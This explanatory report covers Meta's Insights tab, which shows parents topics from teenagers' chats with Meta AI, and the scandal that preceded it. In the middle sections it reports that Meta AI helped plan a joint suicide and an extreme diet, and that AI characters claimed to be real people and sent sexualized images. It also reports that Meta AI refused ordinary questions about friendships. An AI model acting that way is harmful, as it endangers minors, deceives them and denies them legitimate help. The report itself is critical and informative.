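# Meta's Insights tab: what parents can see of teenagers' conversations with Meta AI

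## Meta AI, Teen Accounts and parental supervision

On 23 April 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began showing some parents which topics their teenagers had raised with its chatbot, Meta AI, over the previous seven days. According to The Independent's *Parents can now see what kids are asking Meta AI* (2026), parents in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil got the Insights tab first. The tab lists broad topics such as School or Travel, but does not show the teenager's messages or the chatbot's replies.

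A parent sees this list only if the teenager talks to Meta AI from a Teen Account, the restricted account that Meta gives to users aged 13 to 17. The parent and teenager must also have linked their accounts through parental supervision, a set of optional tools.

### The assistant and the characters

Meta AI is a general-purpose chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. It replies to users' messages, usually called prompts, on subjects such as photosynthesis or after-school snacks. Meta offers it as a separate app and through its AI glasses, and has also built it into Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, so a teenager who messages friends on Instagram already has access to it.

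The tab did not cover all of those places at first. Meta's launch announcement, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, named Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, with a separate list for each, but not WhatsApp. Supervision reached the separate Meta AI app only in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

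AI characters are chatbots on Meta's apps that have invented personas, unlike the assistant. In October 2025 teenagers could still talk to a limited group of these characters about subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. That month Mosseri and Wang (2025), Instagram's head and Meta's chief AI officer, promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* to let parents turn off one-on-one chats with characters. They planned to keep the assistant available to teenagers whatever their parents chose.

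On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause covers anyone who has given Meta a teenage birthday, and anyone who claims to be an adult but whom Meta's age-prediction software flags as a probable teenager. So when the Insights tab launched three months later, it listed only topics from conversations with the assistant.

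Meta also restricts what the assistant will discuss with people under 18. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, the assistant should not engage on suicide, eating disorders, or romantic or sexual subjects, and should point to sources of help where appropriate. These statements describe the intended design, much of which Meta words as a "goal", and do not show how the assistant behaves in practice.

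### Teen Accounts and the 13+ setting

Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in 2024 and places teenagers in them automatically, without requiring a parent's approval. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*, the default settings let only accepted followers see a teenager's posts, block messages from people with no existing connection to the teenager, and blur direct-message images that may contain nudity. They also silence notifications from 10 pm to 7 am and remind the teenager to close the app after 60 minutes of use in a day.

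Teenagers can easily dismiss a reminder, but under a settlement between Meta and a group of state attorneys general, those in the participating US states will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, which they will need a parent's permission to lift (Braun-Silva, 2026). A federal judge entered the settlement on 26 August 2026, which started a six-month deadline for the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026).

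Teenagers aged 13 to 15 need a parent's permission to loosen the existing defaults. Those aged 16 or 17 generally need it only if a parent supervises their account.

The rule is tighter for the 13+ content setting, which is the default limit on what a Teen Account shows and on what Meta AI will say to the teenager using it. Nobody under 18 can choose a looser setting without a parent's permission, and Meta lets parents give that permission only if they have supervision switched on. Even a 17-year-old can't loosen the default until supervision is set up.

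Meta already hid sexually suggestive posts and graphic images from teenagers. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) extended the restrictions to posts with strong language, some risky stunts, and material that might encourage harmful behavior, such as pictures of marijuana paraphernalia. Searches for words like "alcohol" or "gore" stopped returning content. The chatbot's replies should not feel out of place in a film rated for ages 13 and up. Parents can choose the stricter Limited Content setting. Meta aligns another option, "More content", with ratings for ages 18 and up but keeps some extra protections.

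Meta's new "13+" default is its own reading of public guidelines, adjusted after feedback from parents. Fortune (2025) described it as "PG-13 content", after the American film rating, but nobody outside Meta had rated it. By the end of March 2026, Meta had reached an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the film industry body behind the ratings, and had rewritten its announcement to state that the association did not work on the settings, does not rate anything on Instagram and does not endorse the result.

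The 13+ content setting launched in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada in October 2025, and Meta began extending it worldwide on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger in June 2026. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that nine in ten teenagers had stayed in the default setting. That is weak evidence that teenagers like it, since they need a supervising parent's permission to choose a looser one.

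Teen Accounts and parental supervision work only if Meta knows who is a teenager. A child who signs up with an adult's birth date avoids both, so Meta uses software to estimate which users listed as adults are really 13 to 17. On 9 November 2026, Meta said it was extending this system worldwide on Instagram. It expected to bring millions more teenagers under Teen Account settings, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide*.

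### Parental supervision

Teen Accounts apply by default, but supervision requires the agreement of both parent and teenager. A parent can send an invitation, which the teenager must accept, or the teenager can ask for supervision. Instagram tells users that either person can end supervision at any time and that the other will be notified. The one exception to mutual consent is on Meta Horizon, the company's virtual-reality service, where Meta enrolls 10- to 12-year-olds in supervision automatically.

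Only one parent or guardian can supervise a teenager, although one adult can supervise up to five accounts, according to Meta's *Support your teen with supervision*. Two parents therefore cannot both supervise the same teenager, whether they live together or apart.

A teenager who doesn't want a parent to use the Insights tab can decline the invitation to supervision, or accept it and leave later. The parent finds out at once if the teenager leaves, and may well ask why, but Meta does not let a parent impose supervision on an unwilling 15-year-old.

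Before April 2026 a supervising parent could already do quite a lot:

- set a daily time limit, as low as 15 minutes, and schedule breaks from the app;
- see how much time the teenager spent there;
- see whom the teenager had chatted with in the past seven days;
- see whether the teenager was chatting with AI characters, while teenagers still had access to them.

Time spent talking to chatbots counted toward the time limits. Parents could also approve or refuse a teenager's request to loosen a setting, but they could never read messages. Meta describes this as a balance between involving parents and protecting teenagers' "privacy and autonomy".

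The Insights tab follows the same pattern, but it shows parents topics instead of contacts. Parents can learn something from seeing that a teenager has been messaging a cousin or a stranger. With Meta AI the contact is always the same, so Meta needed another kind of summary to inform parents without handing over the text.

### How many teenagers use chatbots, and what their parents know

Between 25 September and 9 October 2025, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. Fifty-nine percent had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI.

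Meta AI's share was 32% among Black teenagers, 23% among Hispanic teenagers and 15% among White teenagers. It was a little higher among those aged 15 to 17 (22%) than among those aged 13 or 14 (17%).

Teenagers who have tried Meta's chatbot may still use another one more. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, asked 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 which AI tool they used most. In the survey, which ran from 18 to 26 March 2026, 40% named ChatGPT and only 2% named any AI from a social media company, a category that includes Meta's AI, Grok and Snapchat's AI. Some of the children were too young for a Teen Account, but even if everyone in that 2% were a teenager, the share among teenagers would be only about 4%. Most of what American teenagers ask chatbots therefore goes to other companies' products, which Meta's Insights tab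 doesn't cover.

Teenagers' use of AI chatbots in general has probably grown since Pew's survey, although the questions differ too much to say by how much. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (27 October 2026) reports a later Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers surveyed, 77% had used AI chatbots or companions in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot".

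The Pew survey asked teenagers what they do with chatbots and asked their parents which uses they would accept, so the two sets of answers can be compared. The teenagers' answers below come from *How Teens Use and View AI* and the parents' from *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, both by McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026).

| Use of a chatbot | Teenagers who have done it | Parents who would be OK with it |
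|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57% | about 80% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% | about 60% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | about two-thirds |
| Summarizing articles, books or videos | about 40% | about two-thirds |
| Creating or editing images or videos | about 40% | about two-thirds |
| Getting news | about 20% | 50% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | under a third |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% | 18% |

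The bottom row is the one that worries people, and surveys disagree most about it. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with an AI, rising to 48% among those aged 16 and 17. That 37% of users is about 32% of all the children surveyed, still well over twice Pew's figure.

Other surveys found higher figures. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, which CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* summarizes for California's school boards, 72% of teenagers had used "AI companions". That is more than Pew found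 that autumn for chatbots of every kind, so the two surveys almost certainly counted different things.

Much of the spread probably comes from wording. A teenager who asked ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test would ruin his grades may not think of that as "emotional support or advice", but he would still count under a question about being stressed. Personal use seems to be common, but it probably can't be reduced to a single number. The students who turned to AI in distress also reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, but JED's Kayla Anderson told NPR that it isn't possible to tell from the data whether chatbots contribute to the distress or distressed students seek them out.

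In the Pew survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Only 18% of parents said their teenager did not use them, half the share of teenagers who said the same (36%), and about three in ten parents were not sure. The 13-point gap therefore seems to come mostly from parents who don't know, rather than from denial. A weekly list of topics could at least tell some of those parents that their child uses Meta AI.

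The Insights tab would not by itself get parents and teenagers talking about chatbots. Roughly four in ten parents told Pew they had never talked with their teenager about them, and parents in households earning under $30,000 a year were less likely to have done so (43%) than those in higher-income households (56%). In Common Sense Media's March survey, 44% of children said no parent or guardian had talked to them about using AI safely. Of the chatbot users in that survey, 17% had seen a chatbot say or show something they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

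## August 2025 to March 2026: the leaked chatbot rules and the promise of parental controls

The Insights tab grew out of a scandal over what Meta allowed its chatbots to say to children. On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which chatbot behavior Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules covered the Meta AI assistant and the other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

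### What the rules allowed with minors

The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on how attractive a child was. One sample reply to a shirtless eight-year-old, listed as acceptable, was "every inch of you is a masterpiece".

Meta did bar its chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, and from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The age in the second rule is odd because Meta AI is open to users from 13 up. As Horwitz quotes it, the rule protected children too young to use the service and did not mention teenagers.

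The standards included a caveat that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. They set the limits of what Meta would tolerate, so they can't show how often its chatbots flirted with children. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. Horwitz's report added evidence that Meta had permitted some of this in writing.

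Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz that a company letting a user post troubling material is different from the company producing it. The difference also matters for parental supervision, because most of Meta's earlier protections for teenagers dealt with what other people might post or send to them, while a chatbot's troubling messages come from Meta's own product.

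### Meta's reply and its first changes

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent it questions earlier that month. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the updated document.

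Meta's word "erroneous" is hard to reconcile with the approval of three departments and the chief ethicist. Perhaps nobody read every example in such a long document, but Meta was using these rules to train its chatbots and corrected them only after a reporter asked.

By late August Meta had also announced changes to how it trained its chatbots. According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, the chatbots were to stop engaging with teenagers on self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content. These changes affected the chatbots' replies but gave parents no new information or controls.

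### Senators, attorneys general and the FTC

The political response began within a day. On 15 August Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation with a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) demanded every draft and final version of the standards by 19 September. Hawley also asked who had decided to change them, and how Meta's chatbots behaved when a user's age was unknown.

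PPC Land reports that, also on 15 August, Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas. On 18 August Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, began investigating the chatbot company Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for making AI characters. He suspected them of misleading children by presenting chatbots as mental health services.

Ten senators from both parties followed on 19 August with a letter asking Meta eleven questions (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). The senators asked Meta to commit to keeping its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children and to stop targeting advertising at users under 18. They also asked how long a minor should spend with a chatbot, and whether Meta had a procedure for directing children at risk of self-harm to help.

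On 25 August the attorneys general of 44 US states and territories wrote to Meta and a dozen other companies. In the letter, published by their national association (NAAG, 2025), they said they were "uniformly revolted" and that the conduct appeared to break their criminal laws. They threatened to hold the companies accountable but did not ask for any particular safeguard. Many of them had already written to Meta in May about celebrity-voiced chatbots that exposed children to sexual content.

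Senator Edward Markey (2025), a Democrat, urged Meta on 8 September to stop minors from using its chatbots until it could show that they were safe, repeating a request he had first made in 2023. He also noted that Meta had told him that year that it trained its models on data from teenagers as well as adults.

That month the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from harm by chatbots acting as companions. Meta and its subsidiary Instagram counted as two of the seven. The others were Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to the FTC (2025), the questions covered:

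- how the companies make money from users' engagement;
- how they develop and approve characters;
- how they test for harm before and after release;
- how they enforce age limits;
- what they tell parents about risks and data collection;
- how they use personal information from conversations.

The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders. They used a power known as 6(b), which lets the agency demand information for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. The orders therefore did not accuse Meta of breaking the law or require it to change anything.

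Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 16 September. Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025). On 18 September, Hawley extended his demand for documents to other chatbot companies. BABL AI reports that Meta handed over some material.

### Common Sense Media's tests with teenage accounts

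Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which had published a test of Meta AI on 28 August, testified at the hearing. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) describes the method. Testers worked with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine, using accounts set up to look like teenagers' and raising subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and dangerous stunts or advice. For Meta, they tested the assistant and the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate Meta AI app.

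Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* reported bad results. Some testers who said outright that they were harming themselves got no crisis resources, although the resources did appear at other times. Meta AI took part in planning a joint suicide and helped a tester design an extreme five-day diet. It agreed when a tester suggested eating an unidentified flower because it "looks delicious". It also refused to answer some ordinary questions about friendships and growing up.

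AI characters claimed to be real people with families, and one told a tester that it had seen her "in the hallway". A character called "Older bro Zach" sent sexualized pictures of himself. The testers saw clear improvement only in sexual roleplay, where Meta's filters for teenage accounts caught much more than before, but still not all. The filters also missed a description of a teacher grooming a student, perhaps because it contained no explicit words.

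Common Sense Media gave the assistant and the characters the same rating, "unacceptable", and recommended that nobody under 18 use either. It also launched a petition against Meta's AI companions, so it was campaigning as well as testing. Its write-up gives examples without failure rates, which is enough to show that the safeguards could fail badly but not how often an ordinary teenager would run into such a failure.

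Some of Common Sense Media's interpretation also goes too far. After the testers exported what Meta AI had stored about one invented girl, it concluded that the memory focused on the most dangerous parts of the conversation. The list contains a lot about hunger and weight loss, but it also includes that she has blonde hair, is shy, runs and wants new clothes. Even so, a chatbot that brings up a girl's weight loss in later chats is worrying.

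Common Sense Media tested Meta AI again that autumn, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, this time using teenage accounts with the companies' protections switched on where they existed. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), dated 14 November, found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but still rated them unacceptable for mental health support. In the accompanying press release, Common Sense Media reported that the chatbots missed warning signs of conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. The improvement may therefore not help a teenager who is in trouble but never mentions suicide or self-harm.

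### The promise of October 2025

None of the four letters to Meta asked for parental controls. Common Sense Media did ask Meta to give parents more control and oversight, and Meta chose this milder request over the group's main demand, which was to remove everyone under 18 until Meta had rebuilt its safety systems.

On 17 October 2025, three days after Meta announced the 13+ content setting, Mosseri and Wang described what supervising parents would get:

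- A parent could turn off a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters entirely.
- A parent who did not want to go that far could block particular characters.
- Parents would see the topics their teenagers discussed with AI characters and with the Meta AI assistant. They would not get the full chats, as Fortune noted.
- The assistant would stay available to teenagers, with age-appropriate protections on by default. Parents would get no switch to turn it off.

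Meta planned to launch the controls on Instagram "early next year", in English, in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They were not yet available, though the press did not always make this clear. eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls* (2025) used the present tense in its headline but gave the later date in the article. In January 2026, Engadget corrected a story to make clear that the controls had not yet launched.

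In August, Common Sense Media said there were "no parental controls". Parents had some supervision tools by October at the latest, but these did not show them what their teenagers' conversations with Meta AI were about.

The plan gave parents more control over the characters than over the assistant. Mosseri and Wang's reason was that the assistant offers "helpful information and educational opportunities", and it can help a teenager who is stuck on algebra. But Common Sense Media had found both kinds of chatbot unsafe. Parents who agreed could not switch off the assistant, so they would have to restrict their teenager's use of Instagram itself.

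### January 2026: Meta removes the characters

Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters before it had delivered any of these controls, most of which were for those characters. It announced the pause on 23 January 2026 in an update at the top of the October post, calling it temporary. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported the decision in Fortune.

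Meta's reason was that it was building a new version of the characters "to give people an even better experience". The promised parental controls would apply to that version. This explains why Meta would not want to finish controls for characters it was about to replace, but not why only teenagers had to stop using them in the meantime.

The announcement came the week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children from its apps (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). A second trial, in New Mexico, was due to start in early February. Character.AI, which was facing several lawsuits over child safety, had announced its own ban on teenagers the previous autumn. The timing suggests that Meta's trials played a part, but Meta has not said so.

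The pause did more than the promised switch would have for parents who wanted their children off AI characters, because it applied to teenagers whether or not a parent supervised them. The switch would have helped only families that had set up supervision. Parents who were happy for a 14-year-old to talk to a character about basketball lost that option.

Access had apparently not returned by December 2026. Meta's announcement carried no notice of a return as late as July. When Meta brought supervision to the separate Meta AI app in October, the tools that Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, described were the topic list and the Limited Content setting, both for the assistant. The promises of October 2025 had therefore turned out as follows:

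| What Meta promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| A switch to turn off all one-on-one chats with AI characters | Overtaken: Meta removed teenagers' access before it offered the switch |
| A way to block particular characters | Overtaken for the same reason |
| Topics from chats with AI characters | Overtaken for the same reason |
| Topics from chats with the Meta AI assistant | Delivered from 23 April 2026 |
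| Continued access to the assistant for teenagers | Kept |

Parents got one new tool. Meta launched it somewhat later than "early next year" implies, but on more apps and in one more country than it had first planned.

### What Meta's staff had said about parental controls

Three days after Meta announced the pause, a court filing in New Mexico showed that Meta employees had argued over parental controls for chatbots almost two years earlier.

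The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of failing to protect children from sexual predators on its platforms. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won the right at a hearing on 7 November 2025 to include chatbot records in the case. Meta had objected in October that producing them so close to the trial would be "entirely infeasible". Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026), citing Wired, reports that Meta's lawyers also tried in January to keep testimony about chatbots out of the trial.

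The filing became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the filing's emails and messages from early 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's global safety head, agreed that such characters sexualize minors.

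In a February 2024 message, an employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens" and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. But according to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and "non-censorship". The summary also mentions racier conversations, which were for adults.

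In March 2024, two employees wrote in messages to each other that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use. One wrote that "we" had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also had doubts, writing in an email that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the company's AI companions. He asked whether Meta really wanted its products "to be known for" that, and predicted a backlash.

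Stone said New Mexico was "cherry-picking documents" to give an inaccurate picture. He argued that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage characters for romance. The February message supports him on both points, though its phrase "at least younger teens" leaves it unclear what Zuckerberg wanted for 16- and 17-year-olds. The replies Reuters quotes do not address the claim about parental controls.

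The evidence for that claim is thin where Zuckerberg himself is concerned. The documents the state cited include nothing he wrote, and the key message is one employee's account of what other managers had said about his decision. The messages are better evidence that staff asked for an off switch and did not get one, since the employee who wrote "we" was describing the group's own efforts. That is consistent with Meta's release of the chatbots without such a switch. Meta promised one only in October 2025, some nineteen months after the exchange, so the word "initially" in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* is fair.

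Meta's staff may also have wanted a broader control than the company later promised. "GenAI" is short for generative AI, which powers both the assistant and the characters. If the employee meant both, Meta never offered parents the control its staff had asked for, because the switch announced in October 2025 left the assistant on.

In February 2026, results from Meta's own tests came out at the New Mexico trial. According to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, internal documents showed that the company's chatbots had failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, told the court that the chatbots broke Meta's content policies in almost two-thirds of cases. Such rates depend heavily on which prompts testers choose, and testers looking for failures choose difficult ones, so the figures don't mean that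 two-thirds of teenagers' chats went wrong.

Working out how many teenagers had such conversations would also require knowing how many use the chatbots. In August 2025, Meta's spokesperson declined to tell reporters how many of the company's chatbot users were minors, according to *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*.

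## April 2026: how the Insights tab works

The Insights tab is one of the supervision tools on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, and parents can open it in the apps or on the web. It lists the general subjects a teenager has asked Meta AI about in the last seven days. According to Meta's help page, a parent finds the list by opening Family Center, where Meta keeps its parental supervision tools, going to the teenager's dashboard and selecting "Topic insights" under "Their AI interactions".

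The list has at most ten topics, and the teenager can see the same ones. The parent can't open the prompts behind a topic or read Meta AI's replies. Meta does not mention the list showing how many prompts the teenager sent or when. One afternoon question about Buddhism and a week of questions about it at two in the morning would apparently both appear as "Spirituality".

The tab shows topics from the seven days before the parent looks. A topic disappears after a week unless the teenager returns to it, and Meta mentions no archive of earlier weeks. A parent who looks once a month would therefore see topics from only about a quarter of that month.

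Each app has its own list, so a parent who checks only one may miss conversations on another. For example, if a girl asks Meta AI about algebra on Instagram and about a breakup on Messenger, the breakup would appear only on the Messenger list.

### The sixteen topics

Meta's launch announcement named six topics as examples: School, Entertainment, Lifestyle, Travel, Writing, and Health and Wellbeing. The help page lists all sixteen with their sub-topics. The table shortens the longer entries.

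| Topic | What Meta files under it |
|---|---|
| Academics | Math, sciences, humanities, skilled professions |
| AI | What AI is, how it works, its implications |
| Business and Shopping | Careers, shopping, finance, insurance, real estate |
| Current Events | Current events and the weather |
| Entertainment | Games, films, television, music, sports, books, celebrities and much else |
| Health and Well-being | Physical health, emotional health, healthcare, substance use and recovery |
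| Lifestyle | Food and drink, fashion, parties, holidays, the home, animals |
| People | Public figures and people who are not famous |
| Places | Cities, parks, buildings, roads, landforms, outer space |
| Relationships | Friendships, families, couples, parenting, community relationships, relationship struggles, self-identity, interactions with AI |
| School | School, learning, teaching |
| Spirituality | Traditional faiths, alternative faiths, spiritualism |
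| Technology | Coding, electronics, social media, data management, tech support |
| Travel | Places to stay, things to do, ways to get there |
| Vehicles | Cars, bicycles, scooters, aircraft, boats |
| Writing | Academic, creative, personal, professional and romantic writing |

Health and Well-being, Relationships and Spirituality might surprise a parent more than Vehicles or Places would. The announcement's examples did not include Relationships or Spirituality.

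The announcement also made the health topic sound milder than the help page does. In the announcement, the categories under Health and Wellbeing "include fitness, physical health, and mental health". The help page omits fitness, lists emotional health instead of mental health, and includes a sub-topic for substance use and recovery. Perhaps Meta revised its categories after writing the announcement, or perhaps it picked the examples least likely to alarm anyone.

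Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and sex have no topic or sub-topic of their own. Questions about an eating disorder presumably come under physical or emotional health, and questions about sex could plausibly come under either Health and Well-being or Relationships. Meta doesn't give an example for any of them.

"Relationships" also covers a wide range. A boy who asks whether he might be gay would presumably come under self-identity, and a boy who asks why his best friend has stopped replying would come under friendships. In both cases, the parent would see "Relationships".

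That topic also includes "interactions with AI". The AI topic is for questions about the technology, such as how a language model works. If a teenager tells Meta AI that it is the only one who understands her, the list would probably show Relationships, so a parent worried about that kind of attachment could miss it by watching only for "AI".

### How Meta sorts prompts

The help page gives sample prompts with the topics they may appear under. A question about photosynthesis in plants on a shady forest floor appears under Academics. A request for the plot of *Dune 2* appears under Entertainment, and a request for an easy after-school snack under Lifestyle. A question about how to code a website may appear under Technology.

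In these examples Meta sorts prompts by subject rather than purpose, which matters most for homework. The photosynthesis question could easily be biology homework, but it doesn't appear as School. That topic seems to be for questions about school itself, such as how to get along with a strict teacher. An English assignment on a novel might appear as Entertainment, since Meta files books there, and a programming exercise as Technology. A parent can't tell from the School topic whether Meta AI is doing the homework, because a child may use the chatbot for every assignment without School ever appearing in the list.

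Another of Meta's samples comes from a teenager whose friend is having trouble with his siblings. The teenager wants to know how to cheer him up, and the prompt appears as Relationships. So would a prompt from the friend himself. The topic does not tell a parent whose problem it is, and teenagers do ask on behalf of friends. (They also say "a friend" when they mean themselves, which no list of topics could sort out.)

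Meta's software leaves out some prompts. If a teenager's messages are too short or have too little context (Meta's example is "hey, whatsup?"), the parent sees "No topics available yet". No topics appear if the teenager hasn't used Meta AI either, so an empty list doesn't show whether the teenager has used it.

The rule depends on a message's length and context, not on how serious it is. "I feel awful" is as short as a greeting and might be too vague to sort. Many chat messages depend on earlier ones for their meaning, such as "why?", "and then what" and "ok but what if she says no". Meta does not explain whether its software reads each prompt alone or with the surrounding conversation. If it reads them alone, a long talk about a breakup might contain only one or two messages it can sort, although one should be enough to put Relationships on the list.

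Parents can see a question's topic even when Meta AI refused to answer or sent the teenager to a source of help instead. Android Central's launch-day report, *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*, stated that if a teenager brings up self-harm or an eating disorder, "that topic will appear in your parent dashboard". This is only loosely true, because neither subject has its own label. A parent would see at most something like "Health and Well-being", which would also appear for a question about hay fever.

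Meta also doesn't describe any mark that would show a parent that the assistant refused a request. A refusal might be the most useful thing on the list, because it would mean the teenager had asked for something Meta considers unsuitable for their age. It would also be useful to know when the assistant should have refused and didn't, as happened in Common Sense Media's tests in 2025, but the list would look the same in both cases. Meta was already developing separate alerts for suicide and self-harm, and these came later in the year.

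### What a parent learns by tapping a topic

According to the announcement, a parent who taps a topic gets a list of the categories inside it. Android Central seems to have taken the list to show which categories the teenager asked about, reporting that the sub-categories let parents "understand the main points of the conversation".

According to Meta's help page, when a teenager's prompt falls under any sub-topic, the Insights tab shows the main topic together with "all possible sub-topics". Meta warns parents not to conclude that the teenager asked about all of them. If that is accurate, a parent who taps Health and Well-being sees the same sub-topics whatever the teenager asked, and these are already listed on the help page.

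The announcement and the help page are technically consistent. In the announcement, Meta promised only the categories that fall within a topic, and substance use falls within Health and Well-being whether or not a particular child has asked about it. But a parent who reads only the announcement will probably expect more detail than Meta provides.

The warning on the help page isn't well written either. To show that a topic does not imply all its sub-topics, Meta gives "interactions with AI" as a sub-topic of Entertainment, but the list on the same page puts it under Relationships. The mistake is small, but it is in the one passage meant to stop parents from misreading the tab.

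Apart from the cap of ten, a parent gets sixteen yes-or-no answers for each app each week, such as whether the teenager's prompts touched on Travel or on Health and Well-being. Tapping a topic adds no information about the teenager's prompts.

Meta seems not to have changed these rules since the spring. It last updated the help page in about early May 2026, judging by the version online in late June. The Taiwanese outlet yam News checked the page when Meta added supervision to the separate Meta AI app in October. Its article *Meta AI家長監護在台上線* (2026) describes the same route through Family Center, the same limit of ten and the same message for prompts that are too short. According to the article, the sub-topics show parents the scope of a topic and not what the child asked. The article names only some of the topics, so it doesn't show whether all sixteen stayed the same.

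Other coverage that week kept closer to the announcement. CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), written for Japanese readers, explains that tapping a topic reveals finer categories but does not mention that these categories are always the same. Hutchinson wrote that the tool "should ensure" that parents see whether their children are asking about worrying topics. It can do that only for topics that have their own label, which most worrying topics lack.

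### An invented example

Suppose two 15-year-olds, Ana and Ben, each send Meta AI four prompts on Instagram in a week. The prompts are invented. Their topics are based on Meta's sub-topics and samples, assuming the software sorts every prompt correctly.

| Day | Ana's prompt | Ben's prompt | Topic for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | How do ferns grow in deep shade? | How do I balance a chemical equation? | Academics |
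| Wednesday | What can I make with eggs and rice? | Do white sneakers go with a suit? | Lifestyle |
| Thursday | How long does a sprained ankle take to heal? | How do I quit vaping? | Health and Well-being |
| Saturday | What happens at the end of *Dune 2*? | Which zombie film is the scariest? | Entertainment |

Parents who open the Insights tab can see topics such as Academics, Entertainment, Health and Well-being, and Lifestyle. If they tap Health and Well-being, they see the subcategories physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery.

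Ana's father, who has not read the help page, notices "substance use" and spends the evening wondering what his daughter has been taking. Ben's mother knows from the help page that the phrase appears for everyone, so she ignores it and misses the one thing she would have wanted to know.

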